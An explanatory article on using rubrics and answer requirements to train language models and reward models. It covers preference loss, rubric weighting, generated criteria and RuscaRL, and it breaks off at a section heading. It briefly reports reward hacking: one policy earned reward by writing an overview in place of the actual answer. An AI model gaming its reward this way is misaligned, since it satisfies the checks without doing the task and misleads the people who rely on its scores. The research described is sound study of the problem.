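# Answer requirements and rubrics for steering generated responses, and whether they improve reward models

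## What are answer requirements, and where do they enter training?

In research on large language models, a rubric is a list of requirements, also called criteria, for what a good answer must contain or avoid. An answer can meet each requirement fully, partly, or not at all, and most rubrics give each requirement a weight in points. A rubric can apply to a single question, such as how to treat a small burn, or to a class of questions, such as all requests for medical advice.

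Researchers first used such lists mainly to grade finished models. From late 2024, they also used them in training, hoping that explicit criteria would make the training signal more reliable, so that a model that learns to score well also learns to answer well. It is hard to tell whether this works, because a rubric can enter training at several points, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. Understanding these points requires knowing how training ordinarily works without rubrics.

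### Learning from preferences

A language model that has only been trained on large amounts of text continues whatever text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong model of this type. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and a note about the Gregorian calendar. In the classic recipe for turning such a model into an assistant, developers train it to follow instructions, train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then adjust the assistant until its answers score highly with the reward model.

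A reward model learns from preference pairs: two answers to one question, with a label saying which is better. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a question and an answer into a single number. The standard way to train it rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the formula gives the probability that A beats B as

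P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training lowers the following quantity, the loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

When the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. When the chosen answer is 2 points ahead, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. When it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. Both the probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would change neither, and a raw score means little without another to compare it with.

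A preference label records which answer was chosen, but not why. If the better answer about burns is also longer, the reward model can lower its loss by learning to reward either sound medicine or length, and nothing in that pair favours the medicine. Each pair pulls on the score difference with a strength of 1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model already scores the truly better answer 2 points higher, a correct label pulls with a strength of 0.12 and a reversed label with a strength of 0.88, about seven times as much. Label noise, the share of pairs whose label is the reverse of what careful people would say, therefore has the strongest effect on pairs the model had ranked correctly.

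Once the reward model is trained, reinforcement learning begins. The model being trained, called the policy, answers a set of questions, and each sampled answer is called a rollout. The reward model scores the rollouts, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that answers with above-average scores become more likely. Lambert describes a common safeguard, a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the starting policy. Training is still meant to change the policy, so its answers come to differ from those in the preference pairs. This difference, called distribution shift, makes the scores less trustworthy while training depends on them. A policy can also learn to raise its reward without improving the quality that the reward was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking.

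Human labelling is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model choose between the answers. A judge is a language model prompted to score or compare answers, without being trained specifically to do so. One widely used prompt instructs the judge to compare answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore length. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. The lower noise may not make up for the higher bias, because random errors tend to cancel out over many thousands of pairs, but consistent ones don't. Several studies have found that judges favour answers in their own style, and a reward model trained on their labels will learn that preference.

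### Rubrics and their scores

The word "rubric" came to machine learning from schools. In *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (ASCD, 1997), an article for teachers, education professor James Popham traces the word to *ruber*, Latin for red. Monks who copied sacred books began each major section with a large red letter, and "rubric" came to mean a section heading. A couple of decades before Popham's article, specialists who scored students' compositions adopted the word for their scoring rules. A rubric, as Popham defines it, has evaluative criteria, a description of each level of quality, and a scoring strategy. The strategy is holistic if the scorer weighs all the criteria together to give one overall judgment, and analytic if the scorer marks each criterion separately.

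Many rubrics for language models omit levels of quality. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call a rubric "atomic" only if every criterion is a yes-or-no proposition, and they treat holistic scoring as a forerunner of rubrics proper. Much of the recent work also uses a new rubric for every question. Popham thought criteria tied to one task were worthless for teaching, but he conceded that they allow faster scoring and closer agreement between scorers, both of which training needs.

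An invented example shows the arithmetic. The question is how to treat a small kitchen burn. Answer A recommends cool running water for 20 minutes and lists the signs that need a doctor. It doesn't mention ice, butter or blisters, and it is 90 words long. Answer B recommends the same water treatment and warns against ice and butter, but it advises the reader to pop any blisters and doesn't mention a doctor. It is 300 words long.

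| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends cool running water for 20 minutes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Warns against ice and butter | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Lists signs that need a doctor | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Stays under 150 words | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Advises popping blisters (a penalty) | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Points earned | | 10 | 4 |
| Score | | 10/13 = 0.77 | 4/13 = 0.31 |

The weights are invented, but the medical advice comes from published guidance. The NHS's *Burns and scalds* recommends the 20 minutes of cool running water and warns against butter and against bursting blisters. Gateshead Health's *Burns and Scalds* also warns against ice.

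The weighted score divides the points an answer earns by the most it could earn, which is the sum of the positive points:

score = (points of all criteria that apply to the answer) / (sum of the positive points).

The denominator excludes the penalty, so a perfect answer scores exactly 1 and a harmful one can fall below 0. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead divide by the sum of all the weights and word each pitfall as something to avoid, so that an answer earns points by avoiding it. With "does not advise popping blisters" worth +4, Answer A scores 14/17 (0.82) and Answer B 8/17 (0.47), which keeps their order but narrows the gap. A bare refusal to help earns 1/13 (0.08) in the table's scheme, for being short, but 5/17 (0.29) in this one, because it also avoids bad advice about blisters. This difference hardly matters for a training method that compares rollouts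 only with other rollouts for the same question, but it matters more for anyone who reads 0.29 as a measure of quality.

Gunjal and colleagues also try a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This avoids choosing weights by hand, as they do in their other version, where an "essential" criterion counts 1.0 and an "optional" one 0.3. However, the single rating doesn't show which criterion lowered an answer's score.

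### Why anyone wants criteria

Some questions need none of this because a program can check the answer. It can compare the answer to a sum with the known result, or run code against tests, and reward the policy with 1 or 0. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has worked very well in mathematics and programming. Gunjal and colleagues point out that it is a special case of scoring with a rubric. If the rubric's only criterion is "matches the correct answer", with a weight of 1, the weighted score is the same as the right-or-wrong reward.

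The burn question has no such key, because two sound answers might not share a sentence, so no program can match them against a reference text. Without a rubric, a developer can train a reward model on preference pairs or ask a judge for an overall verdict. Liu, Jin and colleagues object to both in *The Rules of the Game*, a survey from May 2026. A reward model's standard of quality is stored in its parameters, where nobody can inspect or edit it. A judge with a loosely worded prompt applies whatever standard it has absorbed, and its verdicts are often inconsistent. A rubric is a written standard that people can read and edit. If the burn rubric undervalues the warning about doctors, for example, someone can raise that item's weight from 4 to 6.

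Lambert describes rubrics as a way to get "nearly-verifiable" criteria for such questions. A rubric breaks one large judgment into smaller ones, some of which are easy. A program can check that an answer stays under 150 words, but a judge has to read the answer to decide whether it lists the signs that need a doctor, and the judge can be wrong. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. Its criteria range from whether the answer gives exactly five artefacts to whether the language stimulates curiosity, which is hardly easier to settle than whether the answer is good.

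The invented rubric also gives no points for taking off jewellery near the burn or laying cling film over the burn once it has cooled, both of which the NHS advises. An answer that includes both gives better advice but gets the same score, or a lower one if the extra sentences take it past 150 words.

### Where a rubric can enter

A rubric can go into the prompt of the model that writes the answer, either as the criteria themselves or as an instruction derived from them, such as "mention when to see a doctor and stay under 150 words". This is called rubric-conditioned generation; in unconditioned generation, the prompt contains only the question. Popham similarly wanted teachers to share the criteria with their pupils, so that pupils could appraise their own work. One half of Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is an early version for language models. In that half, as Lambert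 explains, a model repeatedly revises its own answer to fit a principle from a written list, and developers then train on the final revision.

Answer requirements can also enter through rubric-conditioned scoring, where the judge or reward model has the criteria in its prompt when it scores or compares answers. In the training loop of Gunjal and colleagues, for example, a policy with 7 billion parameters writes 16 answers to each question without any criteria in its prompt. GPT-4o-mini then scores the answers with the rubric for that question, and the scores are used to update the policy. The other half of Constitutional AI also uses criteria this way. A model compares two answers against a written principle, and its choice becomes the preference label.

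Finally, a rubric can enter the reward model's training examples in two ways. The first is to include its text in each example. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on records that hold a question, two answers, a label and a rubric, and the model learns to predict the label from the rest. This model needs a rubric for every new question, so they train a second model to write one. The second way is to use the rubric only to produce the answers. A developer could ask one model for two answers to the burn question, one that meets every criterion and one that leaves out the doctor, and label the first as better without anyone comparing them. This is a label by construction, meaning that it follows from the instructions under which the model wrote the answers. The reward model is trained on the question and the labelled pair without the rubric, and later has to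 score answers without one.

The term "rubric-conditioned" is used for all of this, so it is easy to misread. Applied to generation, it describes answers that a model wrote with the criteria in its prompt. *OpenRubrics*, by Liu and colleagues, uses "rubric-conditioned reward prediction" when the scorer has the criteria and "rubric-conditioned training instance" for a training example that contains them. Its answer pairs come largely from existing datasets or from models sampled for the purpose, and Liu and colleagues derived the rubrics afterwards by contrasting the better answer with the worse. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) also applies the term to scoring, using "rubric-conditioned reward" for the weighted sum of criterion scores. A dataset called "rubric-conditioned" may therefore contain answers written to follow a rubric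 or answers written before the rubric existed.

The 2026 surveys classify the field differently. Chen and colleagues sort rubrics by how finely they divide quality and by what they are based on: the task, the model's observed behaviour, or outside knowledge. Shan and Shao arrange methods by generality, from a constitution (one set of principles for every question) to criteria for a single question. *The Rules of the Game* comes closest to sorting methods by where rubrics enter training. Its chart of training methods lists twenty that use rubrics to reward a policy, three that use them to guide the policy, and one that uses them to construct data for reward models. Liu and colleagues warn that their survey may miss relevant work, and a count of papers is a crude measure, but the imbalance is large. Most of this literature is about giving the criteria to the scorer, and far less of it is about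 what a reward model learns from answers that a model wrote to follow a rubric.

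## Who writes the criteria, and what makes a criterion usable?

A physician or a language model could write the burn rubric. A model will write different criteria depending on whether it is given only the question, one good answer, or several answers of mixed quality. Almost all the criteria in this section are for rubric-conditioned scoring, and the models that wrote the answers were not given them.

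### Experts

Criteria are most expensive when subject experts write them. The standard example is HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote its criteria, and each criterion has a weight between −10 and +10. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many, including one about referring people to emergency care. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results against 41,180 HealthBench criteria. About 85% of those criteria were each specific to a single conversation, and about 30% described something to avoid. Each summary had between 2 and 48 criteria, with a median of 12.

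Experts don't agree on how long a rubric should be. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, tested this in a pilot and found that short rubrics missed a case's core content, long ones spread the score over minor details, and most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria. That is more than twice HealthBench's median for broadly similar material, so rubric length probably reflects each project's conventions as well as the medical content.

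Writing expert rubrics is slow. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubricon* that a dataset with expert rubrics can take hundreds of physicians or bankers, but figures for the hours spent on each rubric are hard to find. There is also little data on how often experts agree. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), 94.1% of the cases were each graded by exactly two physicians, so most disagreements have no majority to settle them. Those physicians were judging whether an answer met an existing criterion, and little published work examines whether two physicians working separately would write the same criteria.

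Expert rubrics also appear to have faults. Tkachenko and colleagues dropped the chemistry part of ProfBench, a set of professional tasks, because some of the experts' criteria were vague or hedged and required inconsistent numerical precision. They also found that HealthBench's human-written answers don't score highly under its own criteria. The answers may leave out things that matter, or the criteria may require more than a good answer needs.

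### Models that start from a question or an answer

The simplest method is to give a language model the question and ask it for a rubric. For the burn question, it might return "explains how to treat the burn" and "gives clear, safe advice", which nearly every answer would satisfy. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "rubric drift" for criteria that are generic, invented or unrelated to what answers contain.

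To address this, they also show the model a reference answer. Because any single model has blind spots, Li and colleagues collect criteria from several, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and have a model merge them. They then take two high-scoring answers and ask what would make an excellent answer exceptional. "Is the code correct?" might become a check on whether the code handles a particular edge case efficiently. They do this for about 110,000 questions, and the medical and writing questions average more than 30 criteria each. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, scores only about 0.6 on these rubrics, so a model trained on them has room to improve. But a low average doesn't show that the criteria are good, because arbitrary demands would lower scores too.

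A reference answer can also mislead. If it recommends holding the burn under the kitchen tap, the model may require the kitchen tap and fail an answer that recommends the shower. Tkachenko and colleagues found this problem when they had a model compare answers with an expert's reference and turn the flaws it found into criteria. The new criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices, even where other choices were just as good.

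Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, instead show the model several answers of uneven quality, written by four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They define a requirement as any aspect of an instruction whose absence makes an answer fail. For each instruction, a model with 72 billion parameters lists the ways an answer could fail, as yes-or-no questions, and gives each question a weight from 0 to 100. They made 130,000 of these checklists from real users' instructions.

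Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether the extra answers helped by comparing these "candidate-based" checklists with "direct" ones, which the model wrote from the instruction alone. Assessing 50 instructions by hand, the researchers preferred the candidate-based checklist 56% of the time and the direct one 38%. They rated the candidate-based checklists higher for testing one thing at a time (90 against 68) and for comprehensiveness (82.0 against 74.0). GPT-4o, judging all 500 instructions, also preferred the candidate-based checklists, by 51.2% to 40.6%, but rated them lower for comprehensiveness (64.8 against 69.2). The two evaluations therefore differ on comprehensiveness, although Viswanathan and colleagues describe their trends as consistent.

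They also trained the same policy on each kind of checklist. A judge, helped by small checking programs, scored pairs of the policy's answers against the checklist, and the higher-scoring answer was treated as preferred. The policy then learned from these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. IFEval mostly tests format instructions that a program can check, while InFoBench and FollowBench test open-ended requests with several constraints.

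| Policy | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench: average share of constraints met | FollowBench: all constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 71.4 |
| Trained with direct checklists | 76.9 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Trained with candidate-based checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 75.3 |

On InFoBench, the source of the checklist made no difference. On FollowBench, candidate-based checklists scored about 2 points higher on one measure and 2.5 on the other. On IFEval, the reported score for direct checklists is 76.9, but the four scores behind it average 75.8, so their gap with candidate-based checklists may be wider than reported. The researchers also warn that slight differences on IFEval are probably noise. One of their explanations for the advantage of candidate-based checklists is that the policy had already learned to follow instructions,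 so a checklist that mostly repeats the instruction adds little.

Even the better checklists had gaps. In early experiments, the policy sometimes earned reward for writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added a universal requirement to every checklist, with the full weight of 100. It requires the answer to address the request directly and suit the context, which breaks their own rule that each item should test one thing.

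### Criteria from a known preference

In contrastive rubric generation, a model looks at both answers in a labelled preference pair, along with the label, and works out what separates them. Liu and colleagues used this method to build *OpenRubrics*.

Liu and colleagues start by collecting pairs of answers. From UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scored answers, they take the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question. For instruction following, they rank an answer that passes every programmed check above one that doesn't. For science and medicine, several models answer each question and two existing reward models rank the results. The labels in these two fields are therefore the preferences of other reward models, although Liu and colleagues refer to the labels as human.

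A language model then reads the question, the answers and the labels, and writes two types of criteria: hard rules, which are requirements stated in the question, and principles, which are unstated qualities such as sound reasoning. For example, one question asks for a vivid and unique character, with strong imagery, in fewer than two paragraphs. Its rubric has three hard rules, including the paragraph limit, and five principles, including one to avoid unnecessary elaboration.

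Next comes the consistency filter. The same model reads the rubric and the answers again and predicts which answer is better. Liu and colleagues compute

accuracy = (pairs where the prediction matches the label) / (all pairs for that question).

They keep a rubric only if the model, using it, correctly predicts the preferred answer in at least half of the pairs, and they drop the pairs it gets wrong. Two answers make only one pair, so they keep the rubric only if the model picks the labelled winner. Four ranked answers make six pairs, so if the model gets three right, they keep the rubric with those three pairs and drop the other three.

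This filter is easy to pass. A model guessing at random would keep half of the single-pair rubrics. Even a rubric that contributed nothing would pass if the model could pick the better answer unaided, because the filter doesn't compare the model's choices with and without the rubric.

The filter also changes the data, partly for the better, because it can remove mislabelled pairs. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs have reversed labels, and that the model picks the truly better answer 80% of the time. The filter keeps 720 of the 900 correctly labelled pairs and only 20 of the reversed ones, so label noise falls from 10% to 2.7%. This assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's. If both favour long answers, and the model agrees with 80 of the 100 reversed labels, the filter keeps 800 pairs, of which 80 are reversed, and the noise is still 10%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge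 that their rubrics may still carry biases from the underlying models and datasets.

In both cases the filter discards 180 correctly labelled pairs because the model got them wrong. Many of these will be hard, such as a fluent answer with one subtle error against a plain answer with none. The remaining training data has fewer such pairs, though rollouts from a single policy often differ in such small ways. The filter probably makes the labels cleaner and the examples easier, so a reward model will be more accurate on pairs that passed the filter than in use.

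Criteria written by contrasting answers can also miss what the answers have in common. Answers A and B to the burn question both recommend 20 minutes of cool running water. A model that writes criteria only from their differences would cover blisters and doctors, but might leave out the cool water, which is the most important advice.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from a different team, adds a step before writing the rubric. A model first profiles each answer separately. It chooses the dimensions that matter for the question, such as safety or logical consistency, and supports each judgment with quotes from the question and the answer. A model then uses the two profiles to write a short rubric that explains the preference. The method keeps the consistency filter.

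*CDRRM* argues that rubrics written in a single step contain too many criteria. Most rubrics in the existing data it examined had at least seven. Deleting a few criteria at random from each rubric and retraining the reward model lowered its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points from 95.65%. The paper concludes that many criteria were redundant. But an accuracy above 95% also suggests that the test pairs were easy, and on easy pairs a judge may need very few criteria, or none.

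### What makes a criterion usable

The rules these teams give their models overlap a good deal. A usable criterion tests one requirement, makes sense without the other criteria, and is specific about what an answer to the question should contain. In *Rubricon*, the judge sees an answer and one criterion, without the question or the rest of the rubric, so it could not apply a criterion such as "also covers the other warning signs".

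Two criteria in the burn rubric break these rules. "Warns against ice and butter" contains two requirements, and a judge has no way to score an answer that mentions only butter. It should be two criteria. "Lists signs that need a doctor", worth 4 points, has a worse fault, because the judge has to know which signs count. An answer that sends people to a doctor for slight redness might pass. Someone who knows the medicine could replace it with:

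- Says to get medical help if the burn is bigger than the person's hand (2 points).
- Says to get medical help if the skin looks white or charred (2 points).

*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of criteria. A constitutive criterion contains the knowledge needed to check it, such as "explains that water expands when it freezes because of hydrogen bonding". A presupposing criterion leaves that knowledge to the judge, such as "gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands when it freezes". Four judges' average agreement with Claude Sonnet 4, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.72 for constitutive criteria and 0.61 for presupposing ones. All four judges showed this pattern, but only 59 of the 5,386 items were presupposing. Agreement also doesn't show that the judgments are correct, because if a constitutive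 criterion contains a chemistry error, every judge will apply it.

Zhang and colleagues also rule out near-duplicates and criteria that an answer can meet through its format alone. Adding "recommends cooling the burn" to the burn rubric for 3 points would reward the same advice twice, in effect raising its weight from 5 to 8. An answer can earn the points for the 150-word limit while saying almost nothing, as the bare refusal showed.

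Criteria that begin with "if" also cause trouble. Tkachenko and colleagues give the example of a question about whether lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, is available in a Nigerian village. One criterion required that any mention of the drug's status as an essential medicine be correct. The judge gave 0 to an answer that never mentioned this status, though the criterion didn't apply to it.

### Weights and penalties

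Each project weights criteria on its own scale. *Rubricon* gives critical, major and minor criteria 5, 3 and 1 points, and *QUBRIC* mostly uses 3 for critical criteria and 1 for optional ones. Only the ratios between weights matter, because the score is divided by the total weight. With *QUBRIC*'s usual weights, meeting three optional criteria makes up for failing one critical criterion.

In the burn rubric, the size of one penalty can decide which answer wins. Suppose Answer B also listed the signs that need a doctor and stayed under 150 words. It would earn 13 points, lose 4 for advising the reader to pop blisters, and finish with 9, behind Answer A's 10. If the penalty were 2, Answer B would win with 11, even though it would still give the same bad advice. Zhang and colleagues report that their results are stable across a broad range of weights. This is reassuring about average results,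 but less so about individual questions where the answers' scores are close.

Penalties are hard to write well. One question in HealthBench concerns a friend whose throat is swelling after eating peanuts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told the user to call 911 and added, "What you're describing is anaphylaxis". Gemini 2.5 Flash also said to call for help, but wrote that this "could be anaphylaxis". The physicians' rubric scored Claude's answer higher, at 0.338 against 0.208. At one stage *Rubricon* produced a prudent-sounding criterion that penalized stating with certainty that the condition was or wasn't anaphylaxis. Together with a few other additions, it put Gemini's more hedged answer ahead. Claude's answer led again after the pipeline removed that criterion and six others.

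Most of the other deleted criteria were also prohibitions, such as not reassuring the user that the situation is manageable at home. *Rubricon* discards criteria that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy, and Tkachenko and colleagues argue that nobody can list every conceivable mistake. Discarding such criteria makes sense for ranking finished models, because a criterion that every answer passes doesn't affect the order. It is riskier in training, because the policy changes and may start making mistakes that no model made before, which the rubric would no longer penalize.

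### When the question is the problem

Some questions are too open for anyone to write good criteria for them. Zhang and colleagues give the example "explain machine learning", which has so many good answers that a rubric can't list what they should contain, and the criteria end up vague. Making a question narrower can also cause problems. One user asked what testosterone level is safe for men, and a model told to make the question more specific rewrote it to ask for the upper limit in a 2018 Endocrine Society guideline. The resulting rubric had six criteria, and all four sampled answers failed every one. When every answer gets the same score, reinforcement learning has no difference in reward to learn from.

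*QUBRIC* rewrites the question and the rubric together. Several strong models answer the original question. Another model extracts the key points from their answers, picks one or two, and builds a scenario that leads to them. The testosterone question became a case about an Olympic powerlifter with a morning reading of 1,450 ng/dL. On 10 of the 13 criteria for that version, some of the four sampled answers passed and others failed.

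This is one hand-picked case, and it uses a badly narrowed question for comparison, not the vague original. The evidence about vague questions comes from training results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, where the starting policy scored 71.0. Training with rubrics on the original questions lowered the score to 68.6, while the full *QUBRIC* method raised it to 76.5. Rewording the questions without narrowing them gave 67.1, so better phrasing doesn't explain the gain. When Zhang and colleagues wrote the rubrics from a strong model's answer without contrasting it with the policy's, the score was 71.1.

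They also filter by difficulty, keeping a question and its rubric only if the starting policy's pass rate is between 20% and 50%. Unlike the consistency filter, this one removes the easiest material. Without it, the score dropped from 76.5 to 69.7. That result is a reason to worry about any method that mainly keeps material that is already easy for a model, although the consistency filter measures something different, since it depends on what a judge can recognise rather than what a policy can do.

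*QUBRIC* replaces the user's question with a different one. The original question about safe testosterone levels still has no good rubric, and training on the powerlifter question helps the man who asked the original only if what the policy learns carries over to it.

### How close models come to expert rubrics

Tkachenko and colleagues tested the rubrics from *Rubricon* directly against those of experts. GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics for a task. For each criterion, the pipeline then computes

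edge = (pass rate of answers from a strong model) − (pass rate of answers from a weak model),

and keeps the draft with the highest average edge. The strong model is GPT-5.1 itself and the weak one is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a criterion that merely rewards GPT-5.1's habits can also score well.

Next the pipeline looks for missing criteria to add. One check uses rubric-conditioned generation, in which a model writes an answer intended to meet every criterion so far. A reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric then notes what the answer lacks. After these checks, the pipeline deletes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy. It repeats the adding and deleting once.

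For the test, eight other models answered each task, and a judge scored their answers with both the expert rubric and the generated one. The researchers compared the two resulting rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. ACE covers consumer tasks such as shopping and cooking, and PRBench covers finance and law.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria per expert rubric | Criteria per *Rubricon* rubric | Correlation, *Rubricon* | Correlation, best rival method |
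|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProfBench | 28 | 30.5 | 41.9 | 0.424 | 0.394 |
| ACE | 80 | 7.4 | 25.0 | 0.385 | 0.333 |
| PRBench | 656 | 16.6 | 38.8 | 0.516 | 0.497 |
| HealthBench | 1,704 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 0.388 | 0.365 |

*Rubricon* averages a correlation of 0.428, and the strongest rival overall averages 0.393. The lead is small, and on ProfBench, which has only 28 tasks, it is well within the margin of error. More importantly, a correlation of 0.428 means that even the best of these methods often puts the eight answers in a different order from the experts' rubric. Adding more criteria doesn't fix this, since pooling all five drafts gave rubrics of about 103 criteria and a correlation of 0.402.

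The *OpenRubrics* generator did much worse, scoring 0.119 on HealthBench and 0.071 on PRBench, but the comparison is uneven because it is an 8-billion-parameter model that received only the question. *Rubricon* used GPT-5.1 and sample answers, along with human-written example answers for HealthBench and human-written step-by-step reasoning for PRBench, so its rubrics still relied partly on expert labour. Tkachenko and colleagues still recommend that experts review and improve every generated rubric. They expect this to save an enormous amount of time compared with writing one from scratch, but they don't estimate how many hours.

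## What happens when a model sees the criteria before it answers?

A model's answers score much higher on a rubric when the prompt includes that rubric. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models medical and science questions with and without each question's rubric. On the medical questions, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 33 out of 100 without the rubrics and 78 with them. Across the four models and both subjects, including the rubric added between 31 and 46 points.

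The weights of each model were the same in both cases, so the models could already write the better answers but seldom did. Reinforcement learning can only make an answer more likely once the policy has written it. Suppose a policy includes advice on when to see a doctor in 2% of its answers about burns. In a group of eight rollouts, there is about a 15% chance that at least one includes this advice. In the other 85% of groups, all eight answers fail that criterion, so the policy learns nothing about it. If a line in the prompt raises the rate to 60%, almost every group will contain an example to learn from.

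Someone asking about a burn won't supply a rubric, so generating answers with a rubric helps train a policy only if the policy later writes such answers from the question alone.

### Removing the instructions before training

This problem is older than training with rubrics. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic described context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They had a prompt of fourteen sample conversations that made a language model behave more like a helpful assistant, but it took up space in every request. They therefore trained a copy of the model, without the prompt, to predict the same text that the original predicted with it. Training lowered the quantity

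KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X) ),

where C is the prompt, X is the text that follows, p₀ is the original model and p is the copy. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is 0 when they are identical.

In *Deliberative Alignment* (December 2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI applied a similar idea to written safety rules. They put the relevant part of OpenAI's safety specification in the prompt and had a reasoning model work through it before answering. A judge with access to the specification filtered out poor examples. The researchers then removed the specification from the prompts and fine-tuned a model on the requests, reasoning and answers. Because the reasoning still referred to the rules, the model learned to recall them without seeing them in the prompt.

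A safety specification covers a whole category of requests, so a model can learn its contents. Learning the rubric for a question about a burn would be of little use, because the next question has a different rubric. The model has to learn general habits, such as saying when to see a doctor, from thousands of separate rubrics.

### RuscaRL: criteria that disappear from the prompt

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts criteria into the prompt during reinforcement learning and removes them as training goes on. The method is called RuscaRL (Rubric-Scaffolded Reinforcement Learning), after scaffolding in education, where a teacher helps a pupil with a task that is too hard and withdraws the help as the pupil improves.

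The policy writes eight answers to each question. The prompt lists points to include and points to avoid, so for the burn question, cool running water would go in the first list and popping blisters in the second. The eight prompts contain different amounts of the rubric. In a group of G answers, the prompt for answer number i contains this share of the criteria, chosen at random:

share = (G − i) / (G − 1).

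The prompts range from containing the whole rubric for the first answer to none of it for the last. For the five-criterion burn rubric, the eight prompts would contain 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0 criteria. This keeps the answers varied, which matters because the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), rewards each answer for beating the average of its group.

A second factor multiplies all these shares and falls during training:

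factor = 1 / (1 + e^(125(t − 0.2))),

where t runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. These are the settings for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The factor is 0.92 when 18% of training is over, 0.5 at 20%, and 0.08 at 22%. That is closer to a switch than to a gradual withdrawal, and for nearly four-fifths of training the policy sees no criteria at all. Throughout, a judge scores every answer against the full rubric, including any criteria that the prompt left out.

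For the medical tests, Zhou and colleagues trained on 4,500 HealthBench conversations and held back 500 others. LLMEval-Med has open-ended clinical questions, and MedQA has multiple-choice medical exam questions. For WritingBench, the researchers trained a separate policy on writing tasks with rubrics from GPT-4.1.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HealthBench (500 held back) | LLMEval-Med | MedQA | WritingBench |
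|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 48.0 | 61.8 | 45.2 |
| Rubric used only for scoring | 52.0 | 56.5 | 62.3 | 53.7 |
| RuscaRL | 56.4 | 65.3 | 63.5 | 56.1 |
| Full rubric in every prompt until the end | 36.8 | 56.1 | 57.9 | 45.9 |
| Imitation of GPT-4.1's rubric-guided answers | 38.3 | 52.6 | 60.8 | 62.8 |

Scoring with the rubric accounts for 28.6 of the 33 points of improvement on HealthBench, and showing the criteria adds the other 4.4. Showing them adds more for a stronger policy. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct went from 46.9 to 53.3 with scoring alone and to 61.1 with RuscaRL, which does both. Keeping the whole rubric in the prompt until the end of training does much worse on HealthBench than never showing it, presumably because the policy comes to depend on it.

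The method in the last row of the table is close to context distillation, except that a stronger model writes the answers. It gives the best result on WritingBench, but it lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct from 46.9 to 43.8 on HealthBench. GPT-4.1 scores only 47.9 there, so that policy had little to gain from imitating it. Imitation also provides much of the same benefit as the scaffold. When the 7-billion-parameter policy imitated GPT-4.1 before reinforcement learning, RuscaRL reached 56.9 and scoring alone reached 55.5.

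The choice of judge and the completeness of the rubric affected RuscaRL's HealthBench score more than the scaffold did. With the full rubric, the score was 56.4 with the scaffold and 52.0 without it. Swapping the judge for a faster one lowered the score from 56.4 to 48.9, which Zhou and colleagues call a slight degradation, and deleting half of each rubric at random lowered it to 48.1. A developer with a poor rubric would probably gain more from improving it than from showing it to the policy.

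Zhou and colleagues tested whether the scaffold led the policy to answers it would hardly ever have written before. They compared the probability that the trained model and the original model gave to each test answer, averaged per token (a word or part of a word). The median ratio was 2.19 after RuscaRL and 1.46 after training with scoring alone, which suggests that RuscaRL moved the policy further. The mean after RuscaRL was 5,425, but almost all of that comes from one answer with a ratio of 2.6 million. A high ratio also doesn't necessarily mean a good answer. The answer with the next-highest ratio, about 59,000, scored no better than the original model's answer to the same question.

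### Sampling with the rubric and updating without it

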